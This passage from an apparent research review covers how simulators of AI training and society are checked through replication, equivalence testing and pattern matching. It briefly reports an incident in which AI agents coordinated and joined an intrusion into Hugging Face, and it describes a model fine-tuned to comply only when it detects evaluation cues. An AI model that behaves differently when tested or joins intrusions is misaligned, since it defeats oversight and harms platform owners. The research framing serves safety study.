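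They also report that a regression on starting conditions explains 97% of the variation in the gap changes. The regression predicts the simulation's own output and uses the same stipulated weights, so this result does not validate the simulation. It mainly suggests that a much simpler model would be enough for this question. The 40 rounds still matter for some benchmarks, because applying the weights directly to the companies' starting abilities gives the wrong direction on three of the 13.

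The stipulated choices affect which benchmarks show a widening gap. In the rule-based runs, the gap on the clinical and legal benchmarks widened over 90% of the time with the standard set of benchmarks, but never when the opening set included a test of expert knowledge. The simulation therefore supports the claim that privacy can widen a gap, but it doesn't support a prediction about medical benchmarks in particular.

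Dave and colleagues place their evidence at the lower levels of a hierarchy that has the prediction of new real-world data at the top. Their protocol can't replace that data, but it makes the weak points easy to find. Chassang also varied the seeds and the language model but did not grade the assumptions, so readers must work out for themselves that the rewriting rate might matter.

### Explaining how something could happen

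Defenders of these models usually say that they explain mechanisms and don't forecast. Dave and colleagues call theirs "a laboratory, not a crystal ball". *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)*, which models human-feedback training as a game, makes the related point that such a model lets researchers reason formally where nobody can define a clear benchmark.

The defence works for claims about what is possible. Schelling used coins to show that strong segregation doesn't require strong prejudice, and Dave and colleagues show that private questions don't necessarily make scores more honest. One simulated counterexample is enough to support such a claim if the code is correct, but advice about which policy to adopt is a prediction and needs more evidence.

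Dave and colleagues mostly claim no more than their defence supports. They warn evaluators that keeping part of a benchmark private does not work equally well in every case, state the conditions their finding depends on, and call for a test on real leaderboards. An evaluator could act on the warning without trusting the simulation, by measuring which abilities the public and private parts of a benchmark reward.

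Eicher also urges better and more frequently updated tests, and suggests outside review by bodies with no stake in a model's survival, such as a government standards system. This advice may well be good, but the simulation provides no evidence for it. The adaptive test on its own lowered true value, and because all evaluators in the program behave alike, no run compares independent reviewers with those who have a stake in the outcome.

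Chassang's policy advice includes independent oversight of risky experiments, keeping some advanced models in reserve to monitor others, and training agents to report misconduct. This advice comes from analogies with antibiotic resistance and counterinsurgency, which Chassang reasonably presents as a research agenda, and none of the farming runs tested it. A developer might more plausibly try the pragmatic constitution, but it carries a risk that the experiment did not cover. It instructs an agent to relax its standards when others give humans little. The program always reported the population's generosity accurately, but a real agent could misjudge it, or somebody could mislead the agent into giving less.

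Proving a result mathematically doesn't make the population model behind it any easier to check directly. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) considers copies of an agent that all face the same situation. The environment rewards completing a task in 80% of generations and following a rule in the other 20%, and only rewarded copies reproduce. A population that always pursues the task dies out the first time the rule is rewarded. The population grows fastest in the long run with an 80/20 split between the two behaviors, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time. This result follows from the assumptions and usefully explains why selection might favor mixed behavior. Brennan, Lo and Zhao claim "immediate implications for AI safety" in the abstract, but they also say that their small neural-network experiments don't establish that the same mechanisms govern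 deployed language models.

Real events can make some of the assumptions more believable. Brennan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026 turned a shared software registry into a message board, and about 700 later took part in an intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face. Chassang points out that the agents shared techniques and persuaded others to join, which resembles the spread of principles between farms, although they are not reported to have made full copies of themselves. The incident supports the idea that behavior can spread through a population of agents, but it doesn't test which constitution would last longest.

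Researchers could test part of Eicher's ranking on real models. They could train 20 small models, copy those that score best on one benchmark, train the copies further and repeat this for ten generations, measuring true quality with separate tests not used for selection. At half an hour of training per model, as in Chen and colleagues' searches, each testing policy would take about 100 processor-hours. Ten generations of small models would differ greatly from the AI industry, but they would show whether the policies rank in the same order when the models' beliefs are not just pairs of numbers.

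## Rebuilding a simulator independently

Researchers who can't compare a population model with the real AI industry can still check whether its results follow from its stated rules. The most thorough check is replication, in which someone else rebuilds the program from its description. Replication also works for testbeds that train real models, since two teams can write separate code for the same training method. Agent-based modellers have published rebuilds since the 1990s, and several revealed things about the original programs that their developers hadn't known.

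### Docking two models of culture

In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) asked whether a large simulator built for other purposes could reproduce the results of a small one. They called this kind of comparison "docking", a word borrowed from spaceflight.

The small one was Robert Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. Its agents, which one can think of as villages, sit on a square grid. Each has five cultural features, such as dress or religion, and each feature takes one of 15 values. At each step, the program randomly picks an agent, one of its neighbors and one feature. If the two share the same value for that feature, the agent copies the neighbor's value for another feature where they differ. Similar neighbors therefore influence each other more often. The run stops when every pair of neighbors has either all features in common or none. Axelrod's most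 surprising result was that as the grid gets larger, the number of distinct cultural regions left at the end first rises and then falls.

The large simulator was Sugarscape, by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell. Its agents roam a landscape, gather sugar, trade, fight and reproduce. For the rebuild, they fixed the agents in place, put one on every cell, gave the landscape edges and programmed Axelrod's copying rule. They worked from a draft of his paper and deliberately did not use his source code.

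One detail that caused trouble was that an active agent changed its neighbor's culture in Sugarscape but its own in Axelrod's model. This difference matters at the edges of the grid, where agents have fewer neighbors to change them. Axtell noticed it two months later, while preparing to write up the results.

Axtell and colleagues had noticed the other difference from the start but left it alone because it seemed small. Sugarscape works through a shuffled list of agents, so each acts once per round, whereas Axelrod's program draws an agent at random each time. With 400 agents and 400 random draws, about 37% of agents never act, 37% act once and 26% act more than once. The team had expected most agents to act once.

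The two programs matched in 11 of 12 settings, but on the 20 × 20 grid Axelrod's model ended with 16.25 regions on average and Sugarscape with 9.23. The researchers compared the results using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 40 runs of each program, a gap above 0.304 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and this gap was 0.5. When the researchers switched Sugarscape to random draws, its average rose to 14.8 and all 12 settings matched.

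This exercise produced three standards for agreement between two simulators. Numerical identity means they produce the same numbers, which nobody expects of programs that use chance. Distributional equivalence means their results are statistically indistinguishable. Relational equivalence means they show the same relationships, for example that a result falls as the population grows. The first version of the rebuild failed the distributional standard on the 20 × 20 grid. It met the relational standard because it still produced fewer regions there than on the 10 × 10 grid.

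The work took Axelrod and Axtell about 60 hours between them, not counting the writing. They also needed a meeting to clear up ambiguities in the draft, even though Axelrod's model is simple enough to describe in a few paragraphs.

### Why finding no difference does not establish equivalence

In one of the settings that passed, the Sugarscape rebuild averaged 5.3 regions, 66% more than the 3.2 in Axelrod's model. The test found no significant difference because the researchers had only ten runs of each program and the results varied a lot. A 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.8 to 5.0 regions, so the data are consistent with equal averages and also with a Sugarscape average more than twice Axelrod's.

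An ordinary significance test assumes that the two programs are the same unless there is strong evidence that they differ. Fewer runs provide weaker evidence of a difference, so a team that wants to report a match has an incentive to run its program as little as possible. Axtell and colleagues saw this problem and suggested reversing the test, so that the programs are assumed to differ by more than some margin unless the data rule that out.

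This is now called an equivalence test. Before running anything, the researchers choose a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter for their purpose. If the two programs have true averages μ₁ and μ₂, the assumption to be rejected is

|μ₁ − μ₂| ≥ δ

The usual procedure is to test separately whether the difference is above −δ and whether it is below +δ, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and +δ. More runs narrow the interval, which makes it easier to show equivalence when the true difference is within the margin. When results don't follow a bell curve, researchers can estimate the interval by repeatedly resampling their runs, as Axtell and colleagues recommended. They have to fix the margin δ in advance, because almost any two programs will pass if it is wide enough.

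### An ethnocentrism model that needed several corrections

*Making Models Match* (Wilensky and Rand, 2007) rebuilds a model by Axelrod and Ross Hammond in which agents evolve to favor their own group. Each agent has one of four colors and two rules, one for whether it helps neighbors of its own color and one for whether it helps neighbors of other colors. Helping lowers the giver's chance of reproducing by 1 percentage point and raises the receiver's by 3. In the original model, 76% of agents ended up ethnocentric, meaning they helped only their own color, and 74% of actions were cooperative.

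Uri Wilensky wrote his first version during a conference talk by Axelrod, and it seemed to confirm the result. A closer comparison found 80% cooperation and only 69% ethnocentric agents. Explaining the gap took several attempts:

- In Wilensky's version, neighbors played simultaneously, and in the original they took turns. This looked like the obvious cause, but changing it made no difference. He and William Rand then proved that it couldn't, because each agent's total is the same either way.
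- The graduate student who compared the programs had misread a variable name. She took the number of altruistic agents for the number of cooperative acts. Correcting this did not close the gap.
- The original let agents interact before they reproduced. The rebuild did it the other way round, so new arrivals had no chance to improve their odds of reproducing. The population was smaller and the results noisier.
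- The original shuffled the agents before reproduction. The rebuild kept the same arbitrary order throughout a run, so some agents always had first pick of the empty space. Hammond spotted this one.

The replication paper contains an error of its own. It reports a t-value of 6.0 for one measure in the corrected comparison and concludes that the two programs now differ on that measure. But the means and standard deviations printed beside that t-value give about 1.6, which is not significant.

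The final version came much closer. The intervals below follow from the published averages and standard deviations, with ten runs of each program.

| Measure | Original | Final rebuild | 90% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions consistent with ethnocentrism | 88.5% | 88.7% | −1.2 to 1.6 |
| Cooperative actions | 74.2% | 76.8% | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Ethnocentric agents | 76.3% | 74.7% | −4.3 to 1.2 |

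An ordinary test shows a significant difference only in cooperation. In an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points, only the first measure passes, because ten runs leave too much uncertainty about the share of ethnocentric agents. With a margin of 5 points, all three measures pass, including cooperation, where the difference is probably real but small.

Wilensky and Rand disregarded the remaining difference in cooperation because the original paper's main claim was about ethnocentrism. That is a sensible reading of the claim, but they had chosen cooperation beforehand as one of their three measures and dropped it after the results didn't match. If they had also set an acceptable margin in advance, it would have settled whether the difference could be disregarded.

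The final match is also weaker evidence than a match on the first attempt would have been, because Wilensky and Rand kept changing their program until it matched the original's results, with help from the original code and one of its authors. Their changes show which details matter, but a program adjusted to reproduce a result can't independently confirm it. They advise others to build a first version from the paper alone and contact its authors afterwards.

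### Cooperation that depended on "less than or equal to"

In 2001 Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod published a model in *Nature* in which agents cooperate even though they meet the same partner again only by chance. Each of 100 agents has a tag, a number between 0 and 1 that others can see, and a tolerance. In each generation, an agent meets a few others at random and donates to those whose tags differ from its own by no more than its tolerance. A donation lowers the giver's score by 0.1 and raises the receiver's by 1. The program then compares each agent with another chosen at random and copies the one with the higher score. With three meetings per generation, agents donated 73.6% of the time. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod concluded that donating to others with similar tags can sustain cooperation.

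In *Replication, Replication and Replication*, Edmonds and Hales (2003) rebuilt the model in two independent programs. The rebuilds agreed with each other but not always with the published figures. With three or more meetings, they matched the original almost exactly. With two meetings, agents donated 42.6% of the time in the rebuilds, compared with 4.3% in the published results. Because the two rebuilds agreed, the original program most likely did something its description left out.

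The missing detail was how to break ties between agents with equal scores. The rebuilds broke them at random. When Edmonds and Hales instead let the agent whose turn it was win every tie, the figure for two meetings fell to 4.4%.

They then changed the donation rule so that the difference between tags had to be strictly smaller than the tolerance, not smaller or equal.

| Version | Donation rate, 2 meetings | 3 meetings | 10 meetings |
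|---|---|---|---|
| Published model | 4.3% | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| Rebuild, ties broken at random | 42.6% | 73.7% | 79.4% |
| Rebuild, current agent wins ties | 4.4% | 73.7% | 79.4% |
| Strictly smaller difference required | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tolerance fixed at zero, ties at random | 65.4% | 75.3% | 79.0% |
| Slight noise in inherited tags, ties at random | 3.1% | 4.0% | 12.1% |

Cooperation disappeared completely under the strict rule. Under the original rule, an agent with zero tolerance must donate to an exact copy of itself, because their difference of zero equals its tolerance. Tolerance can't go below zero, so no mutation can produce an agent that refuses its own copies. Under the strict rule, a mutant with zero tolerance can accept donations from its relatives and give nothing back, and its descendants take over.

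The last two rows support this explanation. Agents cooperated just as much when the program set every tolerance to zero, so cooperation didn't depend on tolerating similar tags. But when the program added a little noise to inherited tags, so that relatives were similar but not identical, cooperation mostly collapsed. Edmonds and Hales therefore replaced the original claim with the narrower one that cooperation can arise if agents must donate to others with identical tags and if groups of exact copies can form.

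Even the zero-tolerance result depends on how the program treats ties. When the current agent wins a tie, donation falls to 0.0% at three meetings, probably because all agents start with different tags, so nobody donates and all scores are equal. Each agent then keeps its place, so no group of copies forms.

Other critics had identified the forced donation without rebuilding the program. They argued that tags stop being a reliable guide once agents with identical tags may choose how to behave. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2002) replied in *Does similarity breed cooperation?* and accepted that their agents have no such choice.

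The table shows that a developer who tested a rebuild only at three or more meetings would have seen it match the original to within 0.2 points and missed the difference in how ties work. Both rebuilds also reproduced the forced donation, because they were faithful to the original. Edmonds and Hales discovered the importance of this rule by changing it, after matching the original's results had given them programs they could trust.

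### Seven ambiguities and 128 programs

When the original author doesn't answer questions, a team can build a version of the model for every plausible reading of its description. *Replication of the Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Radax and Rengs, 2009) reports doing this for another model by Epstein. Its agents move around a grid and either always cooperate or always defect. They gain or lose resources with each encounter, die if they run out, and have offspring if they collect enough. In Epstein's version, cooperators eventually made up nearly 90% of the population.

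Radax and Rengs listed seven choices to test, including a few they expected not to matter. For example, one choice was whether a dead agent frees its cell at once or at the end of the round, and another was whether a newborn's resources come out of its parent's. Each choice had two options, which gives 2⁷ = 128 programs. They ran each program 30 times under each of two of Epstein's settings, for a total of 7,680 runs.

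In the setting without a maximum age, 127 of the 128 programs differed significantly from the published results. The remaining program moved all agents together before any of them played, although Epstein had stressed that agents act one at a time. In the setting with a maximum age, seven programs matched the published results, and all seven let agents act one at a time. No program matched in both settings, so Epstein probably used either an assumption that his paper leaves out or slightly different programs for the two settings.

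The comparison also shows which details affect the results. Radax and Rengs compared 64 pairs of programs that differed only in whether agents acted one at a time. The results differed significantly in all 64 pairs, in both settings. The choice of random number generator had no effect.

Epstein's general claim that cooperation can survive held in the rebuilt versions, but the more specific claim that cooperators outnumber defectors did not hold in all of them. When agents had a maximum age, one program that updated all agents together ended with an average of 416 cooperators and 475 defectors. Whether two simulators are relationally equivalent therefore depends on which relationship is being compared, and a team should write that relationship down before making the comparison.

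### Norms that lasted for 100 generations

A rebuild can reproduce the original results and still overturn the conclusion. In 1986 Axelrod modelled 20 agents who can cheat. An agent who cheats gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Any agent who sees the cheating may punish it, in which case the cheat loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. Because punishers lose points, agents stop punishing and cheating spreads. Axelrod then added metanorms, which let agents also punish those who fail to punish. He ran this version five times for 100 generations each, and the norm against cheating took hold every time.

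Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran Axelrod's model 1,000 times, for a million generations each time. After 100 generations the norm was nearly always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. When almost nobody cheats, agents who don't punish are rarely caught, so the willingness to punish can drift down until cheating is worthwhile again.

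Galan and Izquierdo also varied settings that Axelrod had chosen more or less arbitrarily. In his version, an agent could gain at most 3 points from cheating in a round but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. When they divided the costs and penalties of metanorms by ten, the norm collapsed quickly. It also collapsed sooner with a lower mutation rate, and with some other rules for choosing which agents reproduce. When they raised the reward for cheating from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost all runs. More cheating gave agents more occasions to punish those who failed to punish it, which kept the willingness to punish high.

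Galan and Izquierdo point out that nobody in 1986 had the computing power for such an analysis. Stopping runs too early is also an easy mistake to make when comparing training methods. If one method leads after a short run and another after a long one, two teams that both stop early will agree on the wrong method.

### A failed replication and its authors' reply

Michael Macy and Yoshimichi Sato published a model in 2002 to explain why Americans trust strangers more than Japanese people do. Their agents trade either with neighbors or in an open market, and some move to new neighborhoods. With moderate mobility, agents learned to judge strangers and trust rose, but very high mobility destroyed trust. Macy and Sato presented this as a warning for the United States.

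Will and Hegselmann (2008), in *A Replication That Failed*, found the description unclear on several points, such as what signal a dishonest agent sends, and had to choose an interpretation. Their rebuild reproduced the rise in trust but not the breakdown. They wrote that they had asked for the source code by email but had not received it.

Macy and Sato (2008) disputed this in *Reply to Will and Hegselmann*. They had found two emails with questions about the model but no request for code, though Macy regretted not offering it. They also argued that the rebuild supported their theory better than their own results did, since they wanted to explain why mobility raises trust, and trust had broken down only at extreme mobility. They described such simulations as existence proofs, which show that something can happen under stated conditions. That is a fair defence of the explanation but not of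 the warning, which rested on the result that Will and Hegselmann could not reproduce.

The authors then provided the code. *Resolving a Replication That Failed* (Will, 2009) found that it contained an assumption the article never mentions, which was probably unintended. Agents who had just moved did not update their willingness to enter the market until they had spent a full round in the new neighborhood. A new rebuild with this assumption came close to the published results. Without the assumption, the results changed dramatically, and mobility no longer affected trust in strangers.

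With the assumption removed and the learning rate halved, trust nearly doubles as mobility rises from 0 to 0.2, then falls again. So the model can produce the rise and fall, but only with a learning rate chosen after the first correction had made them disappear. Will also noted that the results are highly sensitive to small changes in how agents learn. The exchange took more than a year and improved everyone's understanding of the program, but it provided no new evidence about Japan or the United States.

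### What a rebuild can and cannot reveal

These cases turned up missing details in the descriptions, a probable programming error, a misread measurement and runs that were too short. These are all problems with the program or the conclusions drawn from it, so a rebuild is mainly a form of verification. It can also help with validation when it makes people ask whether a detail is realistic. Wilensky and Rand, for instance, decided that their agents should act in shuffled order because real people don't always act in the same sequence.

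A rebuild cannot reveal an assumption that both teams share. For example, a team that rebuilt Eicher's model from the paper would place the clusters of beliefs where Eicher placed them.

Counting successful and failed rebuilds is also a poor way to summarize the evidence. Devezer and Buzbas (2026) point out that exact replication is rarely possible and that repeated experiments usually differ in ways that matter. Three successes out of four therefore don't imply a 75% chance that the next attempt will succeed. If the fourth team changed how ties work, its failure is evidence about the effect of ties, which a tally leaves out.

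### The same training method in different code

Alignment methods leave just as much to the programmer. A paper may describe PPO in a few equations, but a working version needs dozens of further decisions, such as how to scale rewards and how to treat answers that run too long. Reinforcement learning researchers noticed the consequences of these decisions before PPO became common in language models.

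In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran several public implementations of the same algorithms on simulated robots and found large differences in performance. They also ran one program ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average performance curves differed so much that they could have come from different algorithms.

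*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) examined why PPO did better than TRPO, an older algorithm. PPO's main new idea is to clip each update to limit how much the policy changes at once. But its standard code also included extras that had little to do with clipping, such as rescaled rewards and a learning rate that falls during training. Running both algorithms with and without these extras showed that they accounted for most of PPO's advantage. Someone who compared only the two standard programs would have correctly identified the better one but wrongly credited most of its advantage to the algorithm.

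Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt an OpenAI project that had trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They listed more than 20 details that mattered. One concerns the filler that programs add to short answers so that all answers in a batch have the same length. Many programs use the end-of-answer marker as filler and then ignore all filler during training, so the model never learns when to stop. The team used different base models from OpenAI's and did not expect the same scores. They aimed to reproduce the way results improve with model size, and their success is an example of relational equivalence.

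Implementation details can also reverse a ranking. DPO had beaten PPO in many academic comparisons before *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) identified three details that PPO needs: large batches, rescaling the estimates of how much better each answer is than expected, and slowly updating the reference model toward the model being trained. With these in place, PPO beat DPO throughout the paper's tests. This result also calls for some caution, because a team that tries to improve one method will usually succeed. A fair comparison gives each method the same tuning budget.

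Two codebases, like two population models, can agree because they share an error. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, examined several popular open-source versions of PPO and found that all of them divided the training signal for each answer by the answer's length, although PPO's formula does not. Suppose that two wrong answers each deserve a penalty of 1. In an answer of 100 tokens (the word fragments that models write), each token receives a penalty of 0.01, but in an answer of 1,000 tokens, each receives 0.001, so the model is punished less per token when its wrong answer is longer. A team that docked any two of these programs would have found that they agreed on dividing by length, even though both departed from PPO's formula.

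The code that scores the models needs the same scrutiny. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested published models under one standard setup, and many of the gains reported for reinforcement learning shrank. One popular test, the AIME mathematics exam, has only 30 questions a year, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. The random seed or the wording of the prompt can easily make a difference of that size.

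### Which standard a method comparison needs

A developer who uses a testbed to choose a training method needs relational equivalence, meaning that the rebuilt testbed ranks the methods in the same order as the original. Numerical identity is unattainable for most training, because random seeds and even the order in which processors add numbers can change the result. Distributional equivalence is stricter than necessary, because a testbed can rank the best method first even if it gives that method an inaccurate score.

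Comparing how the two versions rank the methods still requires a margin, or trivial differences will count as failures. Suppose methods A, B and C score 62, 60 and 50 in the original testbed and 55, 56 and 44 in the rebuild. A and B have swapped places. But if the developer decided beforehand that gaps under 3 points don't matter, A and B are tied in both versions and C is worse in both, so the rebuild supports the same decision.

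The number of training runs needed depends on how much final scores vary randomly between runs. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points and A is really 5 points better than B, about three runs per method in each codebase will usually show the difference. If A is really 2 points better, a team needs about nine runs per method in each codebase to have an 80% chance of detecting the lead in that codebase. Showing that A's lead is the same size in both codebases, to within 2 points, takes about 20 runs per method in each, or 80 in total. Those 80 runs take 40 processor-hours with small models that train in half an hour. Few teams could afford them with large models, which is another reason to require only that both codebases rank the methods in the same order.

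Some decisions depend on the scores themselves. If a developer will release a model only when it misbehaves in fewer than 1% of conversations, a rebuild that ranks the training methods in the same order but doubles every rate could change the decision. For that use, the rebuild's rates must match the original's within a margin.

Comparing a rebuilt simulator with the original at every step also helps find mistakes. In *A Guide to Re-Implementing Agent-based Models*, Gürcan, Szczepanska and Antosz (2024) describe moving a model of how people form attitudes from one programming language to another. They copied the original's complete starting state into the new program, then automatically checked the agents' values at every step. The first mismatch shows where to start looking for a mistake. Developers can test training code similarly by giving two programs the same model and the same small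 batch of answers, then comparing the losses before and after one update.

If a rebuild preserves the order of the methods but not their scores, the developer should still find out why before applying the testbed to new methods. A detail that affects all the current methods equally may affect a new one differently. Sugarscape chose agents differently, which cut the number of regions by over 40% but preserved the relationship between grid sizes. In the tag model, how ties were handled made no visible difference at three meetings but a tenfold difference at two.

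## Matching several observed patterns at once

A faithful rebuild of a testbed repeats the original's assumptions, so checking them requires observations of the target process. One matching observation is weak evidence because different mechanisms can produce the same result, which modellers call equifinality. In AlpacaFarm, for example, two simulators agreed with people equally often but ranked PPO and best-of-1024 in opposite orders.

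Ecologists deal with equifinality by requiring a model to reproduce several patterns at once, each of which rules out some of the wrong mechanisms.

### Why a match cannot prove a model true

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (1994) that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true. They were discussing models of groundwater and rock chemistry, such as those for the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but added that the same was no doubt true of many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models.

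Their argument starts from the difference between closed and open systems. A mathematical proof is closed because nothing outside its premises can interfere. In an open system, something outside the premises can. If someone says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home," but goes out in the rain because a relative has died, the statement was incomplete rather than false, since it left out something that could interfere. A groundwater model is open because it depends on incomplete measurements and on assumptions that may not hold at a new site.

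If an open model's output doesn't match the data, modellers know that something is wrong but often can't tell which assumption caused the mismatch. A match is also hard to interpret, because a different model might have produced the same output or two errors might have cancelled out.

Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five groundwater models, none of which had accurately predicted later events. Models that fit past data well often predicted poorly because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because conditions had changed.

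Rykiel (1996) describes how this dispute divided ecologists. Some thought validation was essential, some thought it was impossible, and others thought a model could only be proved wrong. The usual reply to Oreskes and colleagues is that a model can be good enough for a purpose without being true. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, use a definition of this kind from the simulation researcher Robert Sargent. Under his definition, a model is valid if, across the conditions in which people intend to use it, its output is accurate enough for its intended purpose, which for a testbed is ranking training methods.

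Oreskes and colleagues object that somebody has to decide what counts as good enough, and may set the standard too low. This matters less for ranking methods, because developers can state in advance how large a difference between methods they care about. A more serious difficulty is that models are usually meant to predict the future, which the five groundwater models failed to do. Oreskes and colleagues still accept that the more numerous and varied the observations a model matches, the more probable it is that the idea behind it is sound.

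### When tests cannot identify a model's alignment

Equifinality also affects the AI models that come out of training. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks whether a finite set of tests can identify a model's underlying alignment, meaning whatever determines its behavior in every possible situation. Let θ and θ′ be two possibilities. Under θ, the model takes action a with probability

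π_θ(a | h, z)

where h is the interaction so far and z is any clue about whether the model is in a test. Suppose θ and θ′ give identical probabilities in every interaction that the testers observe, but different ones elsewhere. The probability of a whole test interaction is a product of these step-by-step probabilities and the tester's own moves, averaged over the possible clues. Every factor is the same under θ and θ′, so every test result is equally likely under both. No method of scoring the results can tell them apart, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

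The proof is short because the theorem assumes that such a pair exists. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces one. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that complied perfectly when the prompt contained an explicit sign of evaluation, but not when the sign was implicit. This shows that researchers can create the problem deliberately with ordinary fine-tuning, but not how often it arises by accident.

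An invented example shows why the cause can stay hidden. Three agents cross a grid containing lava, and blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another needs the guardrails to find its way. The third takes a dangerous shortcut to save steps whenever it sees few guardrails. All three cross safely in the tests. In real use, where half the layouts have no guardrails, the second agent fails because it gets confused, and the third fails because it chooses the shortcut.

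Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behavior can differ between testing and use:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any behavior, and I measures how much information the clues give about which setting the model is in. If the clues let a model guess correctly 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and behavior can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If it can guess correctly 75% of the time, the limit is about 51 points. So making tests resemble real use is worthwhile even when the resemblance is imperfect.

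Santos-Grueiro's argument leaves tests useful for finding failures and measuring how a model behaves under the tested conditions. But two training methods with equal scores may have produced models that differ under other conditions. To tell these models apart, developers need new kinds of test or evidence from inside the model. They would also have to show that the internal evidence reflects alignment and not some feature of the test.

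### How pattern-oriented modelling works

Volker Grimm and colleagues set out pattern-oriented modelling in *Science* in 2005. A pattern is any regularity in the real system that calls for an explanation. It can be as simple as "this rises when that falls". The method has four steps:

1. Choose patterns at different levels, such as the choices of individuals, the makeup of a group and changes in the whole system over time.
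2. Write down rival mechanisms that might explain them, and build each one into an otherwise identical program.
3. Decide how closely the output must match each pattern.
4. Run every version and reject those that fail.

Each pattern can be weak evidence on its own. Suppose that half of all wrong mechanisms would match any given pattern. Testing against one pattern then rules out only half of them, while testing against six rules out all but 1 in 64 if the patterns are independent. If all six follow from the same fact, they may still rule out only half. This is one reason to look for patterns at different levels, where a wrong mechanism that fits one is less likely to fit the next by chance.

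The tolerance in step 3 should depend on how precisely the pattern was measured. In AlpacaFarm, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a simulator shouldn't be rejected for missing a human win rate by 1 point. But a tolerance of 20 points would accept nearly any simulator.

### How trout choose where to feed

*Analysis of Habitat-Selection Rules Using an Individual-Based Model* (Railsback and Harvey, 2002) applies this approach to trout. The model simulates a 184-metre stretch of Little Jones Creek in California, divided into cells that differ in depth, water speed, food and distance to cover. Every day, each fish moves to the best cell within reach, and larger fish eat first.

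The researchers compared three rules for what makes a cell the best. Under the growth rule, a fish picks the cell where it will grow fastest that day. Under the survival rule, it picks the cell where it is least likely to die that day from anything except starvation. The third rule maximizes "expected maturity", which looks 90 days ahead:

expected maturity = chance of surviving predators and other hazards × chance of not starving × fraction of adult size reached

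They then tested each rule against six patterns from published studies of real fish.

| Pattern in real fish | Growth | Survival | Expected maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest fish holds the best feeding spot, and the next largest takes over if it is removed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fish move to the edges of the stream in a flood | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Young fish use faster water when a larger species competes with them | Yes | No | Yes |
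| Young fish use shallower water when predators are present | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fish use faster water in warmer seasons | No | No | Yes |
| Fish accept more danger when food becomes scarce | No | No | Yes |

The flood pattern did not eliminate any of the three rules. In a flood, the middle of the stream is dangerous and a poor place to feed, so fish move to the edges under all three rules. A modeller who tested only this pattern could have picked any of the rules and reported a success.

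The last two patterns were the most useful because they eliminated both of the simpler rules. Warm water makes fish burn more energy, but its effects on growth and danger are about the same in every cell. The best cell for growth and the safest cell therefore stay the same, and fish that follow either simple rule hardly move. Fish that look 90 days ahead take into account that they will starve unless they eat more. As the water warmed from 5°C to 20°C, they moved from water flowing at 25 centimetres per second to water flowing at 31.

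One of the six matches for the winning rule, expected maturity, was weak. In the studies of predators, young trout moved to water that was both shallower and faster. Simulated trout following the expected-maturity rule moved to shallower water, but its speed hardly changed (from 20.5 to 21 centimetres per second). Under the survival rule, depth and speed both changed in the right direction. Railsback and Harvey explain that the shallow water in one of the original experiments was fast, while their simulated stream also had slow shallow water. This explanation is reasonable, but with a strict tolerance the expected-maturity rule would have matched only five patterns.

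Railsback and Harvey tuned the full model only to the trout's survival and growth over 75 days, so they could still use the six patterns as tests. The results depend on their choice of a 90-day horizon. Over 10 days a fish is unlikely to starve, so the expected-maturity rule would behave much like the survival rule, which failed four tests. Equifinality also remains a problem, because the study eliminated two of the three rules it tested, but some untested rule might match all six patterns too.

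### An illustration with human feedback

The same steps could help developers choose between explanations of human error in a simulated-feedback testbed. In the illustration below, the patterns come from real data or real training, but the mechanisms are simplified and some of the numbers used in the calculations are invented.

Suppose developers disagree about why annotators sometimes prefer the worse of two answers. One explanation is random slips, which each annotator makes independently. The rival explanation is a shared leaning, where all annotators favor answers that agree with the user, even when the user is mistaken. The developers choose four patterns:

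- **Disagreement.** In AlpacaFarm, one person's choice differed from the majority of three others about 35% of the time.
- **Preference for agreement.** *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of human preference data, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching a user's views.
- **Overoptimization.** In AlpacaFarm's runs with human feedback, the win rate rose with the reward and then fell.
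- **Growth of sycophancy.** *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites research in which some kinds of sycophancy became stronger after training on human feedback.

| Pattern | Random slips only | Shared leaning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Yes | No | Yes |
| Preference for agreement | No | Yes | Yes |
| Overoptimization | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Growth of sycophancy | No | Yes | Yes |

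If each annotator makes random errors on 27% of pairs, one person will differ from the majority of three others 35% of the time, the same rate as in AlpacaFarm. If annotators share a bias and make no random errors, they will never disagree.

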